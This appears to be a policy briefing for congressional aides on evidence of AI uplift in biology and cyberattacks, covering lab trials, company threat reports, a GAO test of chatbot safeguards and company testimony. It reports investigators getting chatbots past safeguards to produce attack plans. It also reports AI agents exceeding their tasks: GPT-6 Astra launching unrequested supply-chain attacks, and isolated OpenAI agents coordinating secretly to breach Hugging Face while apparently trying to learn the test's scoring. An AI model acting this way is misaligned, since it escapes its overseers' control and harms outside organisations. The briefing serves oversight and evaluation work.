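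Novices also gain a great deal from AI when they work only on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave beginners several sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Scale Labs, which took part in the research, reports that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat trained experts on several of the tests. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Novices in a laboratory trial that summer had models from the same generation but gained far less.

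### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners in a physical laboratory. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.) Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on five tasks. Together, the tasks model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the researchers used a harmless virus.

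A statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety filters were off. Participants received safety training, but nobody taught them other techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. In the AI group 4 of 77 did (5.2%), and in the internet group 5 of 76 did (6.6%). So few people finished that these figures are very weak evidence of whether AI helps. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, by 7.8% to 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters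 or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

The researchers had planned for many more successes, about 19% in the internet group and 40% in the AI group. Because the tasks proved so hard, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

The researchers also combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves some caution. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of at least some gain is about 85%. The upper limit matches the one for the main result only by coincidence. The evidence leans towards a modest benefit, but it is also consistent with no benefit or a doubling.

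Doubling the internet group's 6.6% success rate would mean 6 or 7 more successes in every 100 attempts at the core tasks. How much that would add to the danger depends on how many people try and how many fail at later stages, and the trial measured neither.

Participants with AI also got further before they failed. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture (keeping living cells healthy and growing), 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger, 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. A company could honestly quote that last pair of figures while a critic quotes 5.2% and 6.6%, so an aide who hears a number from this trial should ask which task and participants it covers.

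The trial left out some of the hardest parts of an attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and the participants did the tasks separately instead of completing one project from start to finish. Other features of the trial may have made AI look weaker than it would be for a determined user. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

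The trial was largely independent, but the industry's Frontier Model Forum helped pay for it and had a representative on its advisory board. The researchers consulted the funders on the design but gave them no authority over it. They also publicly registered their main measure before the participants began work.

### Trials with 2026 models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Reflection ran a small trial of Beam in which novices only wrote plans, and it was just starting laboratory trials in November. Any claim members of Congress hear that the latest models do or don't help novices in the laboratory is therefore an extrapolation.

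Some indirect evidence suggests that a repeat would find a larger gain. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the conversations from the 2025 trial for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. It finds that the models often gave wrong advice, including the wrong materials and methods for assembling DNA, and that 2026 models advise more accurately. A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), cites work in which current models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from made-to-order DNA. Accurate advice is only one part of laboratory success, but the 2025 participants often lacked it.

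Trials are slow by the standards of AI companies. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. METR, one of whose researchers worked on the trial, proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from product releases. Companies could pool the money, or government institutes could run the trials. METR considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than cost.

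Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab could run such trials. It will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. If the lab runs trials, most of its money may come from the companies whose models it tests.

Even a clear result would not translate directly into a risk of attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The likelihood may rise less than novices' success because most human-caused risk may come from accidents or from people who already have the skills, and novices' gains would have little effect on either.

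### The argument from hands-on skill

Sceptics of the biological warnings say making a pathogen depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire by doing and can't easily get from text. A beginner doesn't learn from a recipe what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample uncontaminated. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the *New York Times* that chatbots have so far had a "relatively limited" net effect on biological risk, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of the article. He expects this could change with models built specifically for biology.

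The 2025 trial gives the sceptics some support. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), biologists at SecureBio, dispute this argument in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they maintain that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills. If so, a lack of experience will hold back fewer people than policymakers assume. SecureBio helped write the virology test and exists to prevent pandemics, so its staff have a stake in this debate.

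One result from the trial supports SecureBio's view. Researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without AI or a teacher. Participants did much worse at DNA assembly, partly because the models kept recommending the wrong sequences and materials. Better models can correct such errors, and robots may take over some of the handwork. But the sceptics can fairly answer that nobody has shown novices completing the whole sequence of tasks at a high rate with any model. Settling the disagreement will require another laboratory trial.

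### The developers' danger thresholds

While the evidence is unsettled, developers have to decide how dangerous each model is before they release it. Anthropic and OpenAI have written thresholds for this, and each company judges for itself whether its models have crossed them.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making existing weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true, because a model might speed up a capable team's work without enabling a new kind of weapon. But a member of Congress could reasonably ask what further result would have changed the company's judgment.

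OpenAI grades its models by subject, and the relevant grades here are High and Critical. In biology, High means a model could help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI has applied that grade since it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, at first as a precaution. In cybersecurity, it first treated a model as High in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, again as a precaution. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical grade for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it named Astra its first model at that grade. OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

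A precautionary grade means that the company could not show the model was safe, which is weaker evidence of danger than a test in which the model did something dangerous. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that tests clearly showed its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous biological research. The evidence is no longer certain for current models, and Anthropic has added stronger safeguards "out of an abundance of caution". When an executive tells a committee that a model has reached a danger level, an aide should ask whether the company found the capability or only failed to rule it out.

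### Anthropic's five biological cases

Anthropic's account of that uncertainty appeared in a threat report of 10 September, which covered misuse that the company had found between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases were biological:

- In May, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. A military institute was to carry out the work.
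- A researcher outside the United States spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models confined him or her to the weakest ones, and Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical.
- A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour.
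- A researcher in a state-supported programme used Claude to catalogue animal venoms and design new molecules based on them. The stated purpose was medical.
- Another state-supported researcher redesigned toxins on a computer and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

News coverage stressed that Anthropic had stopped misuse. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) opened with the company's statement that it had blocked efforts including research that could have led to biological weapons. That description fits the first case best, but even there Anthropic only partly succeeded. The platform that had sent the request served dozens of researchers in places where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Its operator returned within days of the ban and changed the software to send biology questions to other companies' models. Claude later gave editorial help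 with papers from the same line of research.

The filters did not stop the pox application and did little to impede the work on venoms and toxins. Anthropic designed them to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, whereas these users were trained scientists whose projects might also produce medicines. The company banned the accounts after investigating, in several cases for using Claude from a country where it isn't available. The report is therefore better evidence of who wants to use these models than of how well filters work.

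The report does not establish that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic calls the people involved working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. It also says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat to which Claude is contributing. When it reviewed 30 days of activity connected with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling the situation "incredibly nuanced".

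Outsiders can verify almost none of this. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and important details of the research, saying that identifying the scientists could put them at risk. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the claims could not be verified and that the media had repeated them without asking meaningful questions. The complaint is fair from the public's point of view, whatever Anthropic's motives for publishing.

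Congress is better placed to check, because Anthropic shared its findings from the chikungunya case with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. An aide with a security clearance could ask which agency received the findings, whether it agrees that the institute is military, and whether it already knew about the research. The aide could also ask the other companies how their models responded to the questions Claude refused.

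One easily checked claim in Anthropic's report is that, to the company's knowledge, no private company had yet publicly shared evidence of potential misuse of its platform to develop biological weapons. But two days earlier, Google had described a person who tried to get a step-by-step guide to making weaponised biological agents from Gemini, according to Capital FM. That attempt shows clearer intent than any of Anthropic's five cases, though it may have been less dangerous, since a person who states his purpose so openly is probably not a skilled attacker.

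### Attacks on computers

Evidence about cyberattacks is easier to check than evidence about biological attacks. A tester can build a copy of a network, have a model attack it and see whether the model gets in. No step depends on a beginner's manual skill, so the gap between computer tests and laboratory results that complicates the biological evidence largely disappears.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs such tests. In its May 2026 article *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it found that progress on its cyber tasks was faster than the earlier trend. In September it reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that other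 organisations install. The Next Web described the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

Astra made those attacks without being asked, against targets outside its assigned task, so the result is direct evidence about agents that exceed their instructions. It also shows that the model has a skill that someone who got past the filters could try to misuse. It doesn't show how often an ordinary customer would succeed with the filters on, or how the attacks would fare against a real company's security staff.

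Companies' reports of cyber misuse are also easier to corroborate than their biological cases. Anthropic described a Russian espionage operation whose methods match public reporting on a known group, Midnight Blizzard, and Microsoft had published its own account of one of the techniques in July. Anthropic also listed technical traces that other companies can look for in their own systems. In a separate study, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity, so the figures leave out anyone it didn't catch. The team contributed some of the results to Verizon's annual report on data breaches.

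An aide should check how these reports use the word "uplift". In its cyber cases, Anthropic uses it to mean gains in the speed, scale and depth of an attacker's work. Its investigators estimate these gains after the fact, without a comparison group of similar attackers who lacked AI. The cases are mostly espionage, theft and extortion. In one of the cases nearest to physical harm, criminals claimed they could control the current in an energy company's home electric-car chargers. Anthropic presents this only as the criminals' claim.

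### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented break-in by AI agents happened by accident between 11 and 13 July 2026. The target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills.

OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

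The intrusion by OpenAI's agents is stronger evidence of capability than any demonstration to a committee. The target was a real technology company that reported the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, so nobody could have staged the result to impress lawmakers. An outside group then examined the agents' records. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, which makes it harder to dismiss the OpenAI case as a one-off.

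The intrusion is much weaker evidence of what a malicious customer could do. OpenAI was running the agents itself, with far more computing power than a lone attacker could easily afford, and a committee would need to know which safeguards were active during the test. No person was trying to use the agents against Hugging Face, so the incident doesn't provide a success rate for attackers with AI to compare with the rate for those without it. The attack does show that a group of agents can break into a real company's systems without a human directing each step. A person who could obtain similar agents without effective safeguards would not personally need all the skills such an attack requires.

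Congress can also learn little from it about mass casualties, because a break-in is only the first step towards stopping a hospital's ventilators or poisoning a city's water. Some hospitals and water utilities may have weaker digital defences than Hugging Face, which would make the break-in easier but not the later steps. There has been no comparable incident in biology. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own or obtaining materials for one.

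A member of Congress worried about an attack on a hospital or water plant should ask for a test on a realistic copy of its systems, defended by the people who operate them. A second team, as skilled as the one using AI, should attempt the same attack without it.

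## Commissioning an independent test of the safeguards

A member of Congress can also commission a test, as Senator Maggie Hassan did. She asked GAO to describe how people could misuse commercial AI tools in ways that would threaten national security or the economy. GAO worked on the request from December 2025 to October 2026, according to CBS News. It released its 61-page report, dated 16 October, on 18 November.

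For a 2024 review of generative AI, GAO had met with commercial developers, who gave it only high-level information about their training data. For Hassan's request, investigators instead posed as ordinary users and didn't tell the developers, so no company could prepare for the test or decline to take part.

Testing public products also avoids a legal dispute over GAO's authority. During a separate audit of the Department of Government Efficiency, one federal agency's general counsel doubted that GAO could audit the agency at a ranking member's request. GAO replied that its authority was "ample", but the agency still did not engage, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*. Hassan was also a ranking member, but her test did not require any agency's cooperation.

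### How GAO ran the test

GAO used survey and web-traffic data to pick the four most-used American chatbots as of April 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the consumer versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Choosing by popularity shows what most people can reach, but it leaves out models that anyone can download, which a careful attacker might prefer because no company would be monitoring their use.

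Investigators tested each of the four platforms once. They randomly assigned two to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Random assignment kept the investigators from giving a platform the scenario in which they expected it to do worst. But with only two platforms per scenario, it could not even out differences between the platforms in each group.

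GAO investigators assembled the plans they assessed from the chatbots' responses, outside sources and their own experience, MeriTalk reported. They checked what they safely could through research, surveillance, site visits and consultations with experts. A bomb squad commander reviewed the explosives instructions and said the devices would detonate, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. GAO modified some checks for safety and left some instructions untested.

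### What the investigators obtained

Every platform refused some requests, but all supplied usable information in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable" but added that the success of a real attack would also depend on factors other than the information the platforms supplied.

IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the plans contained inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and proposed a date on which the expected event was not taking place. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who oversaw the work, told Cybernews that the two platforms in the explosives scenario were "free of hallucinations". That seems inconsistent with the wrong date, because only the explosives plans appear to have given exact dates. He may have meant only the instructions for the device.

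According to CBS News, GAO acknowledged that the details it obtained were not new but said the chatbots had cut weeks or months of planning to hours. If so, their main advantage was speed, which matters if it leaves the police less time to notice the planner, or if the planner would have given up during weeks of research.

Some of the safeguards acted too late to stop an attacker who had already copied the answers. One company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake.

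A high refusal rate isn't much comfort either, because an attacker can ignore the refusals and keep the few answers he needs. Walsh described a discussion with one company about more than 300 of GAO's prompts. The company said that about a third had produced harmless answers, another third had been refused, and many of the rest had led the model to suggest something less harmful. "We got the nefarious information that we were after," Walsh said in an interview quoted by FedScoop.

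### The companies' replies

All four companies told GAO in writing that they had strengthened their safeguards since the spring, but they disputed different points.

Anthropic objected that nobody could compare platforms tested on different scenarios, and that GAO had no measure of uplift because it never tested what a person could do without a model. GAO agreed that its results did not support comparisons, captured one point in time and came from too few trials for statistical significance. It also accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful for measuring uplift, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. So the main benefit GAO attributes to the chatbots, a saving of weeks or months, is a judgement rather than a measurement.

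Anthropic also said it layers its protections because any single one can fail. Layering is sensible, but it doesn't answer the finding, because the investigators got past whatever layers Claude had. The company asked GAO for more detail so it could reproduce the results, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

OpenAI said that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions to the plans from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. This only partly answers the objection, because ChatGPT could have supplied something useful while an experienced investigator developed most of the plan. An aide with a clearance could ask GAO to go through one plan and mark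 the origin of each part.

OpenAI then replayed the requests behind 325 responses on the newer GPT-6 Astra and reported that the model generally refused more and offered safer alternatives. The company said that three of the original responses fell short of its policies and that Astra had refused the prompts behind them. If those three were among the 325, fewer than 1% of the responses fell short, but GAO still obtained a plan.

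A replay is also an easier test than the original because it sends the same questions in the same order whatever the model answers, while a person who is refused can change the next question. OpenAI's check is decent evidence that the route GAO took through ChatGPT no longer works. It doesn't show how well Astra would resist an investigator with another 12 hours, and GAO did not verify the check.

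Google said it took the work "very seriously", described its testing before launch and cited its policy against dangerous uses. That policy will not deter someone planning a murder. Google's better point was that GAO had tested earlier models.

SpaceXAI objected to the choice of accounts, saying that it varies its moderation by customer and that the paid American accounts GAO used carry a lower risk than free or foreign ones. But an attacker in the United States could buy a subscription, even if paid American accounts may be less risky on average. If Grok is more permissive with those accounts, GAO tested the setting that such an attacker would get.

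### What four successes can prove

Hassan told NHPR that the findings are a foundation for ensuring that companies can't release models without critical safeguards (*Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities*, 2026). The findings support some claims better than others.

GAO's tests can refute one claim a company might make to a committee, that its safeguards reliably stop people from planning attacks. A single failure refutes that claim for the version tested, and GAO found a failure on every platform it tried. More trials or a control group would not change that conclusion.

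A few successful attempts give only a rough estimate of how often the safeguards fail. Suppose GAO had made four independent attempts to get past one chatbot's safeguards, using the same version and the same task, and all four had succeeded. The observed success rate would be 100%, but the exact 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 100%. The lower end is the true rate at which four straight successes would happen 2.5% of the time. At a true rate of 40%, they would happen slightly more often than that (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 2.6%). The investigators could therefore have succeeded all four times against a chatbot that resists six attempts in ten.

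GAO's real results can't support even that calculation. Its four tests involved four products with different safeguards and two different tasks. GAO chose the products for their popularity, not at random. The investigators may also have learned from one another, in which case the attempts were not independent. Pooling the results would estimate an average failure rate across products, not the rate for any one of them. For each platform, GAO has one success in one test, which gives an exact interval of 2.5% to 100%.

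The 12-hour figure is an upper limit, so one platform's safeguards could have failed in the first hour and another's in the eleventh. GAO said the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its investigators may have been better at bypassing safeguards than a typical angry loner, but slower than someone who does it as a hobby.

Because the tested models are older, the results are weaker evidence about safeguards in December. More than five months passed between the tests and the report's release, and OpenAI moved from the GPT-5 series to GPT-6 in that time. Newer models may refuse more reliably, as the companies say, but they are also more capable, so a failure today could help an attacker more than the same failure would have in the spring.

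The most important omission for judging the danger is a comparison group working without AI. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for its government, wrote in his 2025 annual report that AI's help with planning attacks could bring "incremental rather than dramatic" gains. He thought lone attackers would probably benefit more than organised groups. He also called the threat "purely theoretical" without more evidence of use in practice, according to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI 'purely theoretical'*.

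Hassan says GAO's report shows that the threat "is no longer theoretical". She is right about the safeguards, which failed in practice. Hall, however, was writing about what terrorists gain from the tools. GAO's test can't show that, because its only participants were federal investigators and it had no comparison group.

### What a committee should ask for in a repeat

GAO, or another body the committee chooses, should recruit similar people and randomly assign them to work with a chatbot and the internet or with the internet alone (the control group), as the biological uplift trials did. Both groups should get the same task and number of hours. Search engines now often put AI-written answers above their results, so the control group would need a search engine without those answers. Experts who don't know which group produced each plan should then score the plans against criteria fixed before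 the work begins. The testers should record how long each stage took, since GAO's claim is mostly about speed. Some testers should have no investigative training.

Twenty successes in 20 independent attempts on one platform would raise the lower end of the interval from 40% to 83%. Comparing platforms would take more attempts. If one platform's safeguards fail in half of attempts and another's in 80%, a test needs about 40 attempts on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing four platforms and a control group would therefore take 200 attempts. At 12 hours each, that is 2,400 hours, or a month's work for about 15 people, not counting the experts' time.

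Testing many scenarios briefly costs less than testing a few at length. Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested 10 chatbots with 18 scenarios in late 2025 and found that most would help plan violence. If they ran every scenario on every chatbot, they tested 180 combinations, compared with GAO's four. A broad test like this is good for measuring how readily chatbots help, but finding out whether the help amounts to a workable plan takes the longer sessions and expert checks that GAO used. A committee could ask for a broad test first and then request long sessions only for the scenarios that worry it most.

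Making 200 attempts could leave the government holding 200 attack plans. GAO had a "rigorous internal debate" about publishing even its four redacted results, Walsh told Cybernews. As in a live demonstration, testers could replace most of the real tasks with harmless ones and run the few that remain in a secure facility.

**Current models.** The testers should record the exact version, date and type of account for every session. A label such as "GPT-5 series" covers several models, so a result reported that way is hard to reproduce, and a company can easily dismiss it. The accounts should include free, paid and foreign ones, which would test SpaceXAI's claim. GAO could brief the committee privately after each round, so that members get results before the final report, while customers are still using the models.

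The test should include at least one model that anyone can download. If that model helps an attacker as much as ChatGPT or Claude does, tighter safeguards on the commercial products would do less good than the headline results suggest, because the attacker could switch to the downloadable one.

Each company should receive the full record of the sessions on its own product and a deadline for fixing what went wrong. A new team should then retest the product using its own approach, because repeating the old prompts would show only whether the company had blocked them. The companies should not know when the testing will happen or which accounts the testers will use.

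Such a test has a partial precedent. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute access to unreleased safeguards and to models without guardrails, and Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its systems. CyberScoop reported that the testers found flaws that the companies then fixed. A retest would benefit from using both testers with that kind of access, who can see why a safeguard failed, and covert testers, who see only what a customer would see.

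The committee needs to include the second round in its original request. GAO usually ends a report with recommendations to federal agencies and later checks whether they acted. Walsh explained that the chatbot report has no recommendations because it reviewed private companies' products. GAO's normal process therefore would not bring the investigators back to check whether the fixes worked.

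## Judging testimony from companies with a stake in the outcome

A controlled test takes months, so committees that open hearings in January will have to rely partly on company witnesses. Those witnesses know more about their models than anyone else in the room, but their employers could gain or lose a great deal from what Congress does. An aide has to decide how much to discount a warning because of that stake.

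### What a company gains and loses by warning

A company's warning can lead to rules that burden its rivals more than itself. Much of the cost of a safety test is the same for large and small developers, so requiring every new model to pass one burdens small developers more. A rule against publishing model weights would hurt companies that give their models away but not those that only sell access.

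Raising the alarm also gives a company an opening to offer Congress a draft remedy, as Anthropic did in October. It may help the company's reputation too, because customers may think a company that talks openly about danger is more responsible than its competitors, and may assume that a model described as too dangerous to release is very capable.

Government restrictions can cause sudden losses. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from the public, and it asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. Warnings also carry a legal risk. If a model later helps someone commit murder, the victims' lawyers could quote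 the chief executive's testimony to show that the company knew of the danger.

The balance of these gains and losses depends on the company's position at the time. A pause in new releases hurts the developer that is about to release the best model and helps the one trying to catch up. An aide should therefore find out what the company plans to release in the next few months before judging what it stands to gain.

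### Research on witnesses and regulatory capture

Congress hears more witnesses from government agencies than from companies. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, catalogued 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 committee hearings between 1960 and 2018. Of the witnesses the paper could classify, 25% were officials from government agencies, 8.9% came from corporations, 6.5% from trade associations, and 8.5% from think tanks and universities.

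Industry witnesses made up a much larger share at early hearings on AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and counted ten industry representatives among the sixteen participants. She also writes that 21 people testified, so the exact share is uncertain. But even ten out of 21 would be 48%, about three times the combined share of corporations and trade associations in the larger study. Some of this gap is expected, because a hearing about an industry usually draws witnesses from it.

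Ban and colleagues also measured how much analysis different witnesses offered by counting words associated with analytical claims in House transcripts. Agency officials and researchers scored highest. The measure reflects how witnesses talk, not whether they are right, and the differences are modest. In an average testimony of about 1,900 words, officials used 32 more such words than ordinary citizens.

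Their findings on who gets invited are more useful to a chair planning for January. Committees call more researchers and officials when they are exploring a subject, and more trade associations and unions when they are considering a specific bill. So a chair who wants independent experts should hear them before she commits to a bill's text. Committees also call fewer agency officials when the president belongs to the other party. If Democratic chairs follow that pattern, they will hear less from CAISI, which has tested the models itself.

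Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which a new Republican majority abolished in 1995. Researchers found that the committees that had relied most on information produced inside Congress then invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses, perhaps because they no longer had advisers who could suggest whom to invite. In a later book, *Hearings on the Hill*, the same researchers argue that partisanship and close competition for control of Congress give party leaders and interest groups more power over what legislators hear.

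Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends government action to its own interests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make it more likely, all of which apply to AI: fast technical change, an industry that knows much more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in a few companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture doesn't require corruption. A member of Congress who has discussed AI mainly with people who build it may sincerely come to see the problem as they do. Both works take a wary view of government regulation, which is a reason to expect them to emphasize its failures.

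Companies can also talk about safety to avoid regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025), which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites, addresses this. For example, a company might describe its voluntary testing in such detail that a mandatory test seems unnecessary. An aide who looks only for companies seeking too much regulation will miss this.

### How far a warning should move a member

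Suppose that, before hearing any warning, a member thinks there is a 20% chance that a claimed danger is real. In 100 such cases, the danger would be real in 20. The three invented companies in the table all warn in 15 of those 20 cases, but they differ in how often they warn when there is no danger.

| Invented company | Warnings when the danger is real (20 cases) | Warnings when it is not (80 cases) | Chance that a warning is true |
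|---|---|---|---|
| Warns equally often either way | 15 | 60 | 15 ÷ 75 = 20% |
| Warns 1.5 times as often if the danger is real | 15 | 40 | 15 ÷ 55 = 27% |
| Warns five times as often if the danger is real | 15 | 12 | 15 ÷ 27 = 56% |

A company that would gain from warning whether or not the danger is real belongs near the top of the table, and its testimony should barely change the member's estimate. But its motive isn't evidence of safety, so she shouldn't go below 20% because of it. And 27% may be enough to justify a cheap precaution if thousands of people could die.

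Nobody can observe how often a company would warn without cause. An aide can get a rough idea by reviewing its track record, looking for statements that hurt its own interests, comparing it with its rivals, checking its public statements against its lobbying, and finding out whether any outsider has confirmed the claim.

### The track record of Amodei's 2023 forecast

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), which Anthropic's chief executive prepared for a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 25 July 2023, describes the company's six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether AI could supply the specialised knowledge needed for harmful uses of biology. Amodei wrote that models could fill in some of the difficult steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He saw a "substantial risk" that, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", models would be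 able to "fill in all the missing pieces" within "2-3 years". Many more people might then have the technical ability to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

He argued partly from the rapid growth of the inputs to AI. By his figures, the number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of algorithms was doubling every year. Multiplied together, those rates come to roughly 6 to 20 times a year. But growth in computing doesn't show how fast a model's help with biology will improve. For that he relied on Anthropic's own study, which the public could not test because he described it only "at a very coarse level of detail" while offering senators a private briefing.

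His window ran from July 2025 to July 2026. By its start, models were already outscoring virologists on written tests. A trial with 153 novices that summer came close to his condition that guardrails be missing, because the models' filters were off. But AI did not fill in all the missing pieces for the novices. The later part of his window remains untested, since no similar trial of 2026 models has appeared.

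In any case, the wording makes it hard to judge whether his forecast was right. "Substantial risk" could mean 20% or 70%. He was also forecasting what models would be able to do, so an absence of attacks would not refute him.

Amodei underestimated another danger. He put the problem of controlling autonomous systems among the long-term risks, which he called "abstract and distant". Less than three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The mistake suggests that he doesn't exaggerate every risk, although a company may also prefer to discuss misuse by strangers rather than the loss of control over its own product. Overall, his record is good enough that a member of Congress should take his next forecast seriously, and she should also ask him to attach a probability to it and name a result that would prove him wrong.

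She should work from the written text, because the forecast changed as people repeated it. Amodei's spoken version, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, leaves out the condition about guardrails. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* shortened the time frame to "as little as two years". Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, said at the hearing that the wait "may be shorter" than two years, according to The Washington Times (2023).

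Leach noticed that promises also lost their qualifications when repeated. Altman told the subcommittee that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At a later hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the qualification. For an aide who wants to quote a witness, the official record of the July hearing, *Senate Hearing 118-108* (2023), is a better starting point than a news story.

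### Statements against interest

People seldom invent facts that hurt them, so a damaging admission deserves more weight than a claim that helps the speaker. In 2023, Amodei recommended that new models pass mandatory safety tests before release. He admitted that the tests might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and said this might be necessary, even though a slowdown would reduce Anthropic's sales.

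It would also have slowed every competitor, so the company making the admission gave up less than it seems. A company gives up more when it accepts a loss that its rivals don't share. Anthropic did so when it kept Mythos Preview off the market in April 2026, but even that had some commercial value. According to the transcript published by Hendrix, Representative Andy Ogles told his subcommittee's June hearing that the most advanced of the new models had gone to roughly 50 large companies. If those companies later become paying customers, the restricted release will have worked partly as a product launch.

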